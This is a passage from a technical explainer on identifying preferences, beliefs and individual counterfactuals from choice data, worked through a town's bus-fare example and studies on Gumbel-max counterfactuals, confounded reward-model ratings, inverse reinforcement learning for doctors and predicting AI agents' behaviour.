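Oberst and Sontag left open whether the Gumbel-max model is the only one that satisfies stability for every set of probabilities. Haugh and Singal report that it is not. They write stability as linear constraints on how often each pair of outcomes occurs together, then search all the models that satisfy those constraints.

We can do the same for the town. Under stability, every bus rider stays on the bus and no cyclist switches to the car. Only the number of cyclists who switch to the bus is unknown, and it can be anywhere from none to all of them. Once that number is set, the shares of the town determine where the drivers go.

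| | No cyclist switches | Gumbel-max | All cyclists switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists who would take the bus | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| Drivers who would take the bus | 40% | 39% | 0% |
| Drivers who would cycle | 20% | 21% | 60% |
| Drivers who would keep driving | 40% | 40% | 40% |

All three columns are stable and reproduce the shares before and after the change. So an analyst who assumes only stability can say that a bus rider would have stayed on the bus, but knows little about whether a particular driver would have switched to the bus or the bicycle.

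An analyst can narrow the range by adding an assumption. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) proposes that, in the imagined situation, an outcome that actually occurred should be at least as likely as it would be for someone we knew nothing about, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't should be no more likely. In the town, 30% of commuters cycle after the change. A driver could have cycled before the change but didn't, so under this rule her chance of cycling after it is at most 30%. Together with stability, this puts the share of drivers who would take the bus between 30% and 40%.

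The Gumbel-max model can break this rule. In an example from Lally and colleagues, three outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the 40% outcome occurs. In the imagined situation, that outcome is impossible and the other two have probabilities of 40% and 60%. The Gumbel-max model changes these to 35% and 65%, so the second of these becomes more likely because it did not occur. Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable, and their rule restores the 40% and 60%.

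The rule is less clearly unreasonable for choices. If a commuter rejected two options, neither can have had a very high noise term that day. Noise is then less likely to reverse their ranking, so the option with the higher utility should win more often. Whether to adopt the rule therefore depends on how we think people choose.

Lorberbom and colleagues pick whichever model best serves a stated purpose, such as estimating the effect of a treatment with the least variance. They acknowledge that no experiment can confirm or reject such a choice. This is a sensible way to speed up a calculation whose answer doesn't depend on the model, but it provides no evidence about what a particular driver would have done.

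### When the noise must be Gumbel

The argument for Gumbel noise is stronger if we restrict how people choose. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value plus a random term, and that a person picks the option with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) uses a 1977 result by John Yellott to show that the random terms in this process must be Gumbel if there are more than two options, the terms are independent draws from the same distribution, and the choice probabilities follow the logit formula (which computer scientists call softmax).

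Copying the options gives some intuition for the result. Suppose we replace each option with ten copies, each with the same utility and its own noise term. Under the logit formula, the probability of choosing from each group of ten equals the probability of choosing the original option. The largest of ten noise terms must therefore have the same distribution as a single term plus a constant. This is true of Gumbel noise, where the constant is ln 10, but not of normal noise, where the largest of ten draws has a distribution with a different shape.

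The theorem doesn't conflict with the table of stable models, because the alternatives in the table need not be Thurstone processes. It also doesn't show that people are Thurstone choosers. The example of the red and blue buses gave a reason to doubt that the noise terms are independent, since a sore knee affects the terms for both buses. The theorem covers only choices in a single situation, so to infer what someone would have done in another, we must still assume that her noise terms would have been the same.

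Ravfogel and colleagues present their use of Thurstone's process mainly as an "appeal to precedent". They apply it to language models, which pick each word at random according to calculated probabilities. They fix the noise behind a sentence and ask what an edited version of the model would have written with the same noise. They also describe a similar study by Chatzi and colleagues, which found that counterfactual texts stayed closer to the originals with Gumbel noise than with the interval method. An engineer can check which method a program uses to draw its words, which isn't possible for a commuter's choices.

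### Asking the same person twice

People often reverse their choices even when nothing obvious has changed. Colin Camerer's *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories* (1989) found that nearly a third of people reversed their choice between two gambles when asked to choose again. John Hey and Chris Orme's *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994) reported reversals about a quarter of the time. Commuters may be more consistent about buses, which are more familiar than gambles, but these rates are too high to treat all noise as a fixed trait.

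Suppose the bus company charges 2 on both Monday and Tuesday, and 60% of the town rides each day. If every commuter's noise stayed the same, nobody would switch between the two days. If everyone's noise were drawn anew each day, 24% of the town (0.6 × 0.4) would ride only on Monday and another 24% only on Tuesday, so 48% would switch. If 25% actually switch, one explanation is that each commuter has a 48% chance of keeping the same noise and otherwise gets a new draw. Under that assumption, the company could predict that about 40% of Monday's riders would ride on Tuesday if it raised the fare to 4.

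The analyst still can't tell what they would have done on Monday at a fare of 4, because the noise that changed overnight could be of two kinds. If it was rain and sore knees, it would have been the same on Monday at either fare, and the answer is 50%. If it arose by chance as each commuter decided, it could have been different at the other fare, and the answer is 40%. Asking about more days would measure the overnight change more precisely but wouldn't show which kind of noise it was. Weather records would help more, because the analyst could then include rain in the model instead of treating it as noise.

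The company could also ask each commuter early one morning to commit to a choice at both fares, and then toss the coin to decide which fare applies. The weather and the condition of the commuter's knees would then be the same for both choices. This method assumes that people would choose the same way if they saw only one fare, which is doubtful if seeing a fare of 2 makes a fare of 4 look expensive.

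Repeated choices also can't show whether noise is a mistake, because people can make the same mistake every time and can have real needs that come and go. A commuter might misread the timetable every day, for example, or take the bus only when she has a heavy bag.

### Taste or error

Whether the noise stands for a real need or a mistake matters a great deal for values. Suppose a person has one option with a utility of 0, and we add a second with the same utility. The person chooses each option with 50% probability in either case.

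Suppose every option has utility 0 and the noise is Gumbel with mean zero. If the noise is real taste, the person gets the utility of the option she picks plus its noise term. Her expected welfare is 0 with one option and ln(exp(0) + exp(0)) = ln 2, or about 0.69, with two, because she can pick whichever suits her better that day. If the noise is error, she gets only the utility, so the second option adds nothing. With a hundred options, the gain over having one would be ln 100, or about 4.6, if the noise is taste, and still zero if it is error.

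Suppose a person chooses an option of utility u with probability p. Her expected welfare is ln Σ exp(u) if the noise in her choices reflects taste, and Σ p × u if it is error. The difference is −Σ p ln p, the entropy of her choices, so the two readings differ more when her choices are less predictable.

We can apply both formulas to the fare trial. As before, driving has a utility of 0, the bus has a utility of 0.41 at a fare of 2 and −0.85 at a fare of 4, and one unit of money is worth 0.63.

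| | If noise is taste | If noise is error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare at a fare of 2 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Expected welfare at a fare of 4 | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| Effect of raising the fare from 2 to 4, in money | −0.89 | −0.79 |
| Effect of closing the bus at a fare of 4, in money | −0.57 | +0.41 |

The two readings nearly agree about the higher fare, but they disagree about whether closing the bus would help or harm commuters. If noise is taste, the 30% who ride at 4 have good reasons that the analyst can't see, and closing the bus hurts them. If noise is error, they would all be better off driving, so closing the bus helps them. Treating all the noise as error is implausible here, because some riders live next to the stop. That assumption would be more plausible if the options were complicated insurance plans.

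Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often adopt the taste reading without discussing it. Villin and colleagues, for example, score a learned reward by how much the resulting behaviour loses on a measure that adds entropy to reward, so the demonstrator's randomness counts as a benefit.

An experiment can provide some evidence about the source of the noise. Suppose the company makes its timetable much clearer, and this halves the spread of the noise without changing what the bus is worth. Ridership would rise from 60% to 69% at a fare of 2 and fall from 30% to 16% at a fare of 4. This would suggest that much of the noise came from misreading the timetable. If ridership didn't change, real differences between commuters would be a better explanation, although commuters might also be making mistakes that a clearer timetable can't correct. Either conclusion assumes that people's choices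 reflect their values better when they have clearer information.

### Caring more or choosing less noisily

The unit of utility in a logit model is the scale of the noise. If that scale is s, the probability of choosing an option with utility u is proportional to exp(u/s), so choice data determine u/s but not u or s separately.

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. For example, the fare at which the average commuter is indifferent between bus and car is a ratio of two utilities, so doubling both doesn't change it. The money values in the last table are also ratios. The scale matters when an analyst compares how strongly different people feel.

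Suppose Dana takes the bus on 90% of days and her neighbour takes it on 60%. If both have the same noise scale, the bus is worth 2.20 more than the car to Dana and 0.41 more to her neighbour. If the town can keep only one of their two routes, adding up utilities favours keeping Dana's. But if the neighbour's noise scale is six times as large as Dana's, the bus is worth 2.43 more than the car to the neighbour, and the same sum favours keeping her route. Assuming a common scale therefore gives more weight to people who choose consistently.

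An analyst can sometimes measure the noise scale from choices where the stakes are known. If someone picks a prize of 2 over a prize of 1 90% of the time, and cares only about the money, one unit of money is worth 2.20 times her noise scale. To apply this scale to her commute, the analyst must assume that she is equally noisy about prizes and buses. Villin and colleagues take the scale as known in their main results. They report that their guarantees still hold if the assumed scale is wrong, but with an extra error that grows with how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour.

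### Testing conclusions against other noise

An analyst who can't justify a noise distribution can check how much her conclusions depend on it by repeating the analysis with another common distribution. For the bus at a fare of 6, probit predicts that 10% will ride, logit predicts 11%, and uniform noise predicts zero. The agreement between probit and logit is only limited evidence that the choice of distribution doesn't matter, because the two curves have similar shapes.

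Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, propose a more thorough test. They consider every distribution within a chosen distance of the assumed one, whatever its shape. Among those that fit the observed choices and the rest of the model, they find the smallest and largest values of the prediction. They then repeat the calculation at larger distances. The assumption can affect a prediction both when the analyst estimates the utilities and when the analyst predicts choices under the new policy, and their method allows for both effects.

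In a simplified version, we keep the logit utilities and the two measured figures for the bus, but move some commuters to other places in the noise distribution. If we move up to 5% of the town, ridership at a fare of 6 could be anywhere from 6% to 16%. If we move up to 11%, it could be as low as zero. We would have to move 19% to reach the upper limit of 30%, where everyone who rides at 4 also rides at 6. A company that needs at least 5% of the town to ride could therefore rely on the forecast only if it thinks logit is nearly right.

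Christensen and Connault find a similar asymmetry in a model of choices over time, and warn that tests using only very small changes can miss it. They also show that as the distance from the starting distribution grows, the range approaches the bounds an analyst would get without assuming any shape for the noise, provided the starting distribution is broad enough. Readers can then see how much of the answer came from the assumed shape.

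Individual counterfactuals need a different test, because they also depend on how the noise carries over from one situation to another. Lally and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest probabilities of each counterfactual outcome across all the causal models that fit the same data. Without further assumptions, these bounds often run from 0% to 100%. They are that wide for the town's bus riders, so anywhere from none to all of them might have stayed on the bus.

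The shares may also be uncertain. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) finds the range of Gumbel-max answers when each probability is known only within limits. Suppose the true shares after the change were 46% for the bus and 34% for the bicycle, instead of 50% and 30%. The bicycle's share would have grown proportionally more than the bus's, and the Gumbel-max model would predict that about 2% of bus riders switch to cycling. Sampling error of this size barely affects the answer, whereas replacing the Gumbel terms with a single number cut into intervals could change the prediction to a third of bus riders.

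## Which causes lie behind the choice: confounding and beliefs

The coin toss in the bus company's trial made the commuters who faced a fare of 4 comparable to those who faced a fare of 2. In most records of choices, the options were not assigned at random. People decide where to live, what to search for and which doctor to see, and the causes of those decisions can affect both the options they face later and what they choose.

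Suppose half the town's commuters have a parking space at work. Of those with a space, 40% would ride at a fare of 2 and 10% at a fare of 4. Of those without one, 80% would ride at 2 and 50% at 4. These average to the 60% and 30% from the trial. The company then stops setting fares by coin toss and charges more on routes into the centre, where few people can park, so 90% of commuters without a space face a fare of 4 and 90% of those with a space face a fare of 2. Ridership is now 44% among people facing a fare of 2 and 46% among those facing a fare of 4. A logit model fitted to these records would imply that commuters slightly prefer higher fares.

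Parking is a confounder because it affects both the fare a commuter faces and whether she rides. An analyst who knows which commuters have a parking space can study those with and without one separately, and will find that the higher fare cuts ridership by 30 percentage points in each group. Without that information, the analyst will get the wrong answer however many commuters she observes.

### Three conditions

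Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the assumptions needed to predict hypothetical choices from observed ones. They study ratings of language models' answers, in which a rater sees a question and two answers and picks the one she prefers. Developers fit a logit model of reward to many such choices, then use it to train the language model. They want the reward model to be accurate for answers that nobody has rated.

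Three conditions are enough:

- **Consistency.** The choice we observe is the one the person would make in the situation we recorded. This would fail for the bus if some employers secretly refunded the fare, because "a fare of 4" would then describe two different situations.
- **No unmeasured confounder.** What people would choose is unrelated to which situation they end up in. The coin toss ensured this, and charging more in the centre broke it.
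- **Positivity.** Every combination of a question and two answers has some chance of reaching a rater. This would fail for the bus if everyone without a parking space paid 4, because no record could show what they would do at 2.

If all three conditions hold, the share of raters who preferred the first answer among those who saw the pair equals the share of all raters who would have preferred it had everyone seen the pair. The log-odds of that share then give the difference in reward between the two answers, as they did for the bus and the car. The conditions don't specify how one person's choices in two situations are related, so they support policy predictions but, like the trial, don't determine individual counterfactuals.

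When the analyst has recorded the confounder, the second condition only has to hold among people with the same value of it. But positivity becomes more demanding, because each kind of person must have some chance of facing every situation.

### Raters who write their own questions

Many companies collect ratings from people who use the language model for their own purposes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users, receive answers full of technical terms, and tend to like such answers. Expertise therefore affects both the answers a rater sees and her preferences among them.

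Suppose 90% of experts and 20% of other people prefer a technical answer to a plain one. If experts write 90% of the specialised questions, 83% of the ratings on those questions will favour the technical answer. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn that specialised questions call for technical answers, and a patient who asked one would probably get an answer she didn't want.

Assigning the questions to raters at random would remove the confounding. If half the raters were experts, 55% would favour the technical answer. That average is correct but describes neither group, so a developer who wants to serve both still needs to know who is asking. Random assignment may also weaken consistency. A rater who would never ask the question may judge an answer by how impressive it sounds, whereas someone who needed the answer would care whether she could use it.

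Positivity can't hold literally for text because there are too many possible answers for people to rate them all. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a rater's reward depends on a limited number of features, such as truthfulness, length or tone. The data must then include every combination of these features, which is still a strong requirement. For example, complete answers are rarely short, so ratings contain little evidence of how much people value completeness and brevity separately.

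In their first experiment, the researchers measured how much harm such correlations do. They used a public set of answers scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. Simulated raters gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions three quarters. The researchers then trained reward models on sets of answers in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees, and tested how often each model predicted the preferred answer.

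| Correlation between the two scores in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new answers with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on new answers with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Accuracy in the first row falls by less than two points, so a developer who tested only on answers like those in training would hardly notice a problem. In the second row it falls from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would score 50%. An example shows why. The simulated raters prefer an answer that scores 2 for truthfulness and 4 for following instructions to one that scores 4 and 2, by 3.5 to 2.5. A model with the two weights swapped would score the other answer higher by the same margin. When the two scores nearly always rise and fall together, training includes few pairs like this, so it does little to correct the weights.

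The effect matters outside the experiment too, since the correlation in the full set of answers is 0.63. More data would help, though. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that none of their training sets had a perfect correlation, so the difficulty is a shortage of informative pairs, like the shortage of airline routes without Southwest.

### When the rater's aim decides the question

The second experiment dealt directly with confounding. In a well-known set of ratings, some raters judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The first group mostly wrote requests for assistance, and the second wrote requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The two aims can conflict, since a full reply to a dangerous request may be more helpful while a refusal is more harmless.

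Other researchers had added synthetic labels for how each group would have judged the other group's questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these to vary how often a rater's aim matched the type of question, from half the time (equivalent to random assignment) to always. They gave the reward models each rater's aim as an input, then tested the models on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness rater judging an answer to a dangerous request.

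When aim and question type always matched in training, every model's accuracy on mismatched cases fell to just below 55%. The training data contained no helpfulness ratings of dangerous requests, so the models could not learn from it what a rater judging helpfulness would prefer in those cases. All the models improved when aim and question type matched less consistently.

The model's design also mattered. The simplest version treated the rater's aim as one more input. A second version summarised the answer in the same way for every rater, then scored the summary separately for each aim, and did significantly better. A third added a network that predicted the rater's aim from the summary, and trained the model to produce summaries that made this prediction difficult. This discouraged the model from using the type of question to predict what the rater would like, and it helped most when confounding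 was strong.

These gains depended on knowing each rater's aim, which companies usually don't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from their background and past behaviour. They also recommend deliberately varying one feature of an answer at a time. In other words, developers should run more trials like the bus company's, because no model design can fully replace the missing comparisons.

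### Options the chooser never noticed

An analyst can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. Suppose a town opens a bicycle-hire scheme next to its bus stops, and 10% of commuters use it while 90% take the bus. Under a logit model, the utility of taking the bus is higher than that of hiring a bicycle by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. But if only 20% of commuters have noticed the scheme, half of those who know about it use it, so for them the model gives the two options equal utility.

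Consistency fails when an analyst records a choice between a bus and a bicycle but most commuters took the only option they knew about. If one of them later notices the bicycles and hires one, her choices will seem to violate the revealed-preference axioms even though her ranking never changed.

If we don't know who noticed the scheme, we can conclude only that between 10% and 100% of commuters would choose a bicycle if they knew about it. If a survey shows that 20% noticed, the upper limit falls to 90%, because half of those who noticed, or 10% of all commuters, chose the bus. To arrive at exactly 50%, we would have to assume that the commuters who didn't notice have the same tastes as those who did. But people who like cycling are more likely to notice a row of bicycles, so noticing is confounded with preference.

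Telling people about the option would provide better evidence. Suppose the town sends leaflets to a random group, which raises the share who know about the scheme from 20% to 60% and the share who use it from 10% to 22%. Of the people who learned about it from the leaflet, 30% chose to cycle (12 of the 40 percentage points). This is well below the 50% among people who noticed the scheme on their own, which suggests that keen cyclists did notice it first. If everyone knew, between 22% and 62% of the town would hire a bicycle, depending on what the remaining 40% chose. These figures assume that the leaflet only informs people, but one with a photograph of a smiling cyclist may also persuade them.

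### Inferring a doctor's priorities

Confounding also makes it hard to learn what experts are trying to achieve. A doctor deciding whether to give a patient a drug chooses between two possible futures for that patient, but the records show only the one that happened. *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) estimates the unrecorded one and describes the doctor's reward in terms of both.

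In their main example, a treatment shrinks a tumour but causes side effects. The reward for an action is

reward = *w*₁ × expected tumour volume + *w*₂ × expected side effects,

where each expectation depends on the action and on the patient's whole history. A doctor who wants both to be small has two negative weights. If *w*₁ is further from zero than *w*₂, she accepts more side effects in order to shrink the tumour, so she treats more aggressively.

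The method first estimates from past records how each measurement would change under each possible treatment. It then adds up the expected outcomes of the doctor's actual decisions, counting later outcomes for less. Next, it picks random weights, finds the best treatment policy for someone with those weights, and uses the estimates to predict that policy's totals. If these differ from the doctor's, it adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and recalculates the policy and its totals. It returns the weights whose best policy comes closest to the doctor's totals. Because the method uses estimates to predict the outcomes of a new policy, nobody has to try it on real patients.

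The estimates require the same three conditions as the ratings. One is that there is no hidden confounder, which is a strong assumption in a hospital. Suppose a treatment raises the survival rate of frail patients from 30% to 50% and that of stronger patients from 70% to 90%. A doctor sees equal numbers of each and treats 80% of the frail patients but 20% of the stronger ones. Then 58% of treated patients survive, compared with 62% of untreated patients. If frailty isn't in the records, the treatment appears to reduce survival by 4 percentage points, although it raises survival by 20 points in both groups. An analyst who trusted these figures could conclude that the doctor was willing to lose patients.

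Bica and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows how much the doctor discounts later outcomes, and that her weights don't change over time. They tested the method on 10,000 simulated patients, treated by a simulated doctor with weights of −0.3 for the tumour and −0.7 for side effects. Over ten runs, it recovered these weights better than the alternatives. A version that didn't correct for confounding usually got the order of the weights right, but its estimates varied much more from run to run. A version that also ignored the patient's history failed to recover the weights. The policies learned by the full method and these two versions matched the doctor's decisions 82%, 78% and 63% of the time, respectively.

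They then applied the method to 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Lowering the patient's temperature got the most weight, followed by the white blood cell count. The learned policy matched 83% of the doctors' decisions. Both findings agree with medical guidelines. This is encouraging, but nobody knows the doctors' true weights.

Fever and a high white cell count are signs of a dangerous infection, and doctors presumably care about the infection, so the result doesn't show that they value a normal temperature for its own sake. A drug that lowered the temperature without affecting the infection would separate the two explanations. If doctors cared only about temperature, they would be just as happy with that drug as with an antibiotic. Records of antibiotic use can't show which they care about, because antibiotics usually change the infection and the temperature together.

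The weights also depend on what the doctor expects. Bica and colleagues say they don't assume doctors calculate these outcomes, and they present the weights as a description of how doctors effectively behave. That is enough for comparing hospitals, but it can mislead as a measure of values. A doctor who overestimates how well antibiotics work will prescribe more of them, and the method will record her optimism as a stronger wish to lower temperatures.

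### One umbrella, several explanations

A false belief can make a harmless goal look harmful. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the customer's address. An observer who assumed that the map was correct would conclude that the drone's goal was to block the road.

Even when a person's beliefs are sensible, we may not be able to separate them from her values. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever carrying it would lower her utility by less than 2. She may expect a 20% chance of rain and lose 10 if she gets wet, since 0.2 × 10 = 2, or she may expect a 50% chance of rain and lose only 4. She may also believe the umbrella prevents only half the loss, in which case a 40% chance of rain and a loss of 10 give the same threshold.

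| Chance of rain she expects | Loss if she gets wet | Share of the loss she thinks the umbrella prevents | Most trouble she accepts now | Most trouble she would accept after a trusted 50% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | All | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 4 | All | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 10 | Half | 2 | 2.5 |

Watching her on more days like these would only confirm the figure of 2. But the right advice differs between the rows. If the chance of rain is really 50%, the umbrella works perfectly and the burden of carrying it is 3, the person in the first row leaves it at home when taking it would leave her 2 better off on average, while the person in the second row is right to leave it.

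In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), Koch, Imai and Strzalecki describe the general problem. If utility and beliefs are both subjective, a high value can mean either that a person thinks an outcome is likely or that she cares about it a great deal. They solve this by having the decision-maker rank policies across populations with different, known probabilities, such as one policy in a healthy city against another in a sick one.

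The last column of the table applies the same idea to the umbrella. If she believes the forecast, it replaces her own estimate with a known one, and the three explanations then predict different behaviour. If the person in the first row instead gives the forecast only half the weight and expects a 35% chance of rain, she will accept trouble of up to 3.5. An analyst who thought she had adopted the forecast's 50% would then calculate her loss as 7 instead of 10.

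Structural economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations. If it rains on 20% of such days, they set her belief to 20% and calculate a loss of 10. This is a reasonable starting point when people have years of experience, as commuters have with the weather. It is less reasonable for rare events such as floods, because most people have little experience to correct their estimates.

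### Beliefs about what would have happened otherwise

Some people also care about how an outcome compares with the one they gave up. Koch and colleagues consider a judge who must either release an arrested person or set cash bail. Suppose 83% of people would avoid another arrest if released, and 86% would if given cash bail. If the judge releases people anyway, an analyst who looks only at these averages may conclude that she cares little about crime.

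But the judge may be more concerned about causing harm than about failing to prevent it. If each person's outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who gives the arrests that bail prevents half as much weight as the arrests it causes will weigh a benefit of 7 against a harm of 12, and so choose release.

The conclusion depends on what the judge believes about response types. If she thinks bail never causes an arrest, it must prevent one for about 2% of people, and the same values would lead her to set bail. No experiment can show which belief is correct, because the beliefs differ only about individual counterfactuals. To infer her values from her decisions, an analyst would therefore have to know which belief she holds. Bica and colleagues' method doesn't allow for a concern about individual counterfactuals,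 because its reward depends only on the expected outcomes of the action taken.

### Recovering causal beliefs from preferences

A person's choices can also depend on what she thinks causes what. Halpern and Piermont's theorem, which recovers a causal model from a full ranking of interventions, shows how far preferences can reveal such beliefs. Halpern and Piermont require the ranking to satisfy five axioms:

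- **Cancellation.** Suppose two lists of plans contain the same actions the same number of times in every possible situation. She can't then rank every plan on the first list at least as high as its partner on the second, and one of them strictly higher. Among other things, this rules out circular rankings.
- **Model uniqueness.** She may be unsure about background conditions such as the weather, but once they are fixed she has no doubt about how everything else turns out.
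- **Definiteness.** After any intervention, each remaining variable has some value that she would be indifferent to setting by hand. Dana's indifference to clearing the aisles, which revealed a belief about fares and crowding, is an example.
- **Centeredness.** Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
- **Recursivity.** Causes never run in a circle.

Most of these conditions are mild, but the second and fifth exclude some reasonable people. A commuter may not know whether higher fares reduce crowding. Or she may believe both that higher fares reduce crowding and that crowding leads the company to raise fares. Those beliefs form a cycle unless the model has separate variables for each week.

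A ranking has a causal representation of this kind exactly when it satisfies all five axioms. The causal model is unique if, after every intervention, each remaining variable has only one value that she would be indifferent to setting by hand. This condition fails when she doesn't care about a variable. For example, if she doesn't care whether the driver plays the radio, we can't learn from her ranking whether she thinks the fare affects the radio.

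The theorem establishes that the causal model is unique, but not that the probabilities or utilities are. In Halpern and Piermont's framework, utility can depend on every detail of the world, including background conditions such as rain. We can therefore lower the probability of rain and keep every expected utility the same by proportionally scaling up all utilities on rainy days and scaling down those on dry days. To determine the probabilities, we need a further assumption, such as that carrying an umbrella is equally annoying in wet and dry weather.

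The theorem also requires an enormous amount of data, because it assumes that a person ranks every possible conditional plan. For example, a model might have three variables that she could intervene on (the fare, crowding and delays) and one background condition (the weather), each with two values. She can leave each of the three variables alone or set it to either value, which gives 27 interventions. A conditional plan can prescribe a different intervention in each of the 16 possible situations, so there are 27¹⁶ plans, or about 80 billion trillion.

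An analyst interested in one causal belief needs only a few of these comparisons. But they have to reveal indifference, which is hard to observe because a commuter who picks one of two plans may have had no preference between them. The results also cover only single decisions. Halpern and Piermont leave multi-step plans to later work, so the theorem doesn't cover a commuter who buys a car with next year's travel in mind.

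### Predicting choices in a new environment

Even if we know exactly what an agent wants, we may be unable to predict what it will do when its surroundings change if we are unsure what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much can still be predicted. The paper is about AI systems, but its argument applies to any chooser who meets its assumptions. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to some causal model, and that the observer can see how much utility the agent gets. It also assumes grounding, which means that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the facts in the environment where it was observed.

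In one example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments. 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, at which all patients do well on treatment A and half do well on treatment B. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the system choose?

The second drug changes nothing for the 40% who would have been at that level anyway. How the other 60% would respond to being moved there is unknown, because whatever kept their blood pressure at a different level may also affect their health. Treatment A would therefore help between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment B between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match everything the system has experienced. In one, A helps 80% and B helps 20%, while in the other, A helps 40% and B helps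 80%. An observer can't tell which model the system believes, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

We can rule out a decision only when its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. For this example, that means

P × (success rate of A) > P × (success rate of B) + 1 − P,

where P is the share of patients already at the new level of blood pressure, and the success rates are those for patients at that level. With success rates of 100% and 50%, the inequality holds when P is more than two thirds. If 90% of patients were already at that level, A would help at least 90% of all patients and B at most 55%, so the system would choose A whatever else it believed. Bellot and colleagues prove that this test, in a more general form, can't be improved. Whenever it fails, some causal model that fits the agent's past behaviour would lead it to take the decision we hoped to rule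 out.

Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range, as it did for payoffs on the structural view. So can knowing more about its causal beliefs. If the system believed that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and health, it would expect success rates of 100% and 50% for everyone and choose A. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, we can't rule out any decision.

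Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that we can observe the agent's utility. If we know the utility fully, the system could rate A as worse than B by at most 40 percentage points. If the system instead pursues its own idea of health, and agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy by the hospital's measure, it could rate A as worse by up to 64 points. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, the limit is 100 points, which excludes nothing. People who study human values usually start close to that last case, because they are trying to find out how what they can measure relates to what the person cares about.

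### Recovering beliefs when the utility is known

When we know what someone wants, we can infer what she believes from her choices. Suppose getting wet is as bad for the umbrella carrier as 10 units of trouble, and the umbrella would keep her completely dry. If she will accept at most 2 units of trouble to carry it, she must expect a 20% chance of rain. If she will accept up to 6 units on days when her barometer reads low, she must expect a 60% chance on those days.

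We can't yet tell whether she thinks the barometer predicts rain or causes it, because either belief would produce the same choices. To find out, a friend can push the needle down by hand while she watches. If she still accepts trouble only up to 2, she treats the needle as a sign of the weather. If she now accepts up to 6, she treats it as a cause, or hasn't understood what her friend did.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a general result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Bellot and colleagues cite it as a reason to think that any AI system able to solve tasks in many environments behaves as if it has a causal model. An agent that ignored the difference between a falling barometer and a tampered one would do badly in environments where people tamper with barometers. If an agent does well there, that is evidence that it can tell them apart.

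We can infer the exact probabilities only if we know the loss. If the loss from getting wet is 20 instead of 10, the same choices imply that she expects a 10% chance of rain on ordinary days and 30% when the barometer is low. The loss can't be less than 6, because her choices on low-barometer days would then require a chance of rain above 100%. But the test with the friend works for any of these losses, since it depends only on whether her behaviour changes when the needle does.

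## When predicting a choice is enough, and when welfare needs more

A bus company planning its fleet needs to know how many people will ride at a new fare, but not what the ride is worth to them. Many policy questions likewise require only a prediction of what people will choose. For some of these, an analyst can give a single answer even though choices over time leave one payoff in each state undetermined.

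Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) work out when observed choices are enough to predict behaviour after a policy change. Many payoff functions fit the same choices. If they all predict the same behaviour after the change, the prediction is identified, and the analyst can use any of them. If their predictions differ, the forecast depends on an assumption about payoffs that the choices can't confirm.

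### What the payoff functions have in common

Three sets of payoffs fit the records of the commuter who bought a car in 20% of the months she started without one and drove in 90% of the months she started with one. The table shows what each set implies about driving or taking the bus every month from now on, leaving out the noise, when each month counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

| | Selling the car brings 0 | Selling the car brings 3 | Payoff is the log of the choice probability |
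|---|---|---|---|
| Starts without a car, always drives | −0.33 | −0.33 | −2.56 |
| Starts without a car, always takes the bus | 0 | 0 | −2.23 |
| **Difference** | **−0.33** | **−0.33** | **−0.33** |
| Starts with a car, always drives | 3.26 | 6.26 | −1.05 |
| Starts with a car, always takes the bus | 0 | 3 | −4.31 |
| **Difference** | **3.26** | **3.26** | **3.26** |

The totals vary but the differences don't, and any other payoffs that fit her choices would give the same differences. In matrix form, the choices determine

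(I − βF_a)⁻¹ r_a − (I − βF_J)⁻¹ r_J

for any two actions *a* and J, where the first term is the worth of always choosing *a* and the second is the worth of always choosing J. They don't determine either term separately. A prediction is identified when it depends on the payoffs only through these differences.

Suppose the government pays the commuter 1 whenever she buys a car. This changes each difference by a known amount, so all three sets of payoffs give the same forecast. She will buy a car in 29% of the months she starts without one and drive in 84% of the months she starts with one. She keeps her car less often than before because replacing it is cheaper.

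If the government instead cuts the cost of buying by 30%, the forecasts differ. That cost is 3.26, 5.96 and 1.61 in the three sets, so a 30% cut is worth 0.98, 1.79 or 0.48 to her. They predict she will buy a car in 29%, 37% or 24% of the months she starts without one.

### Which changes have a single forecast

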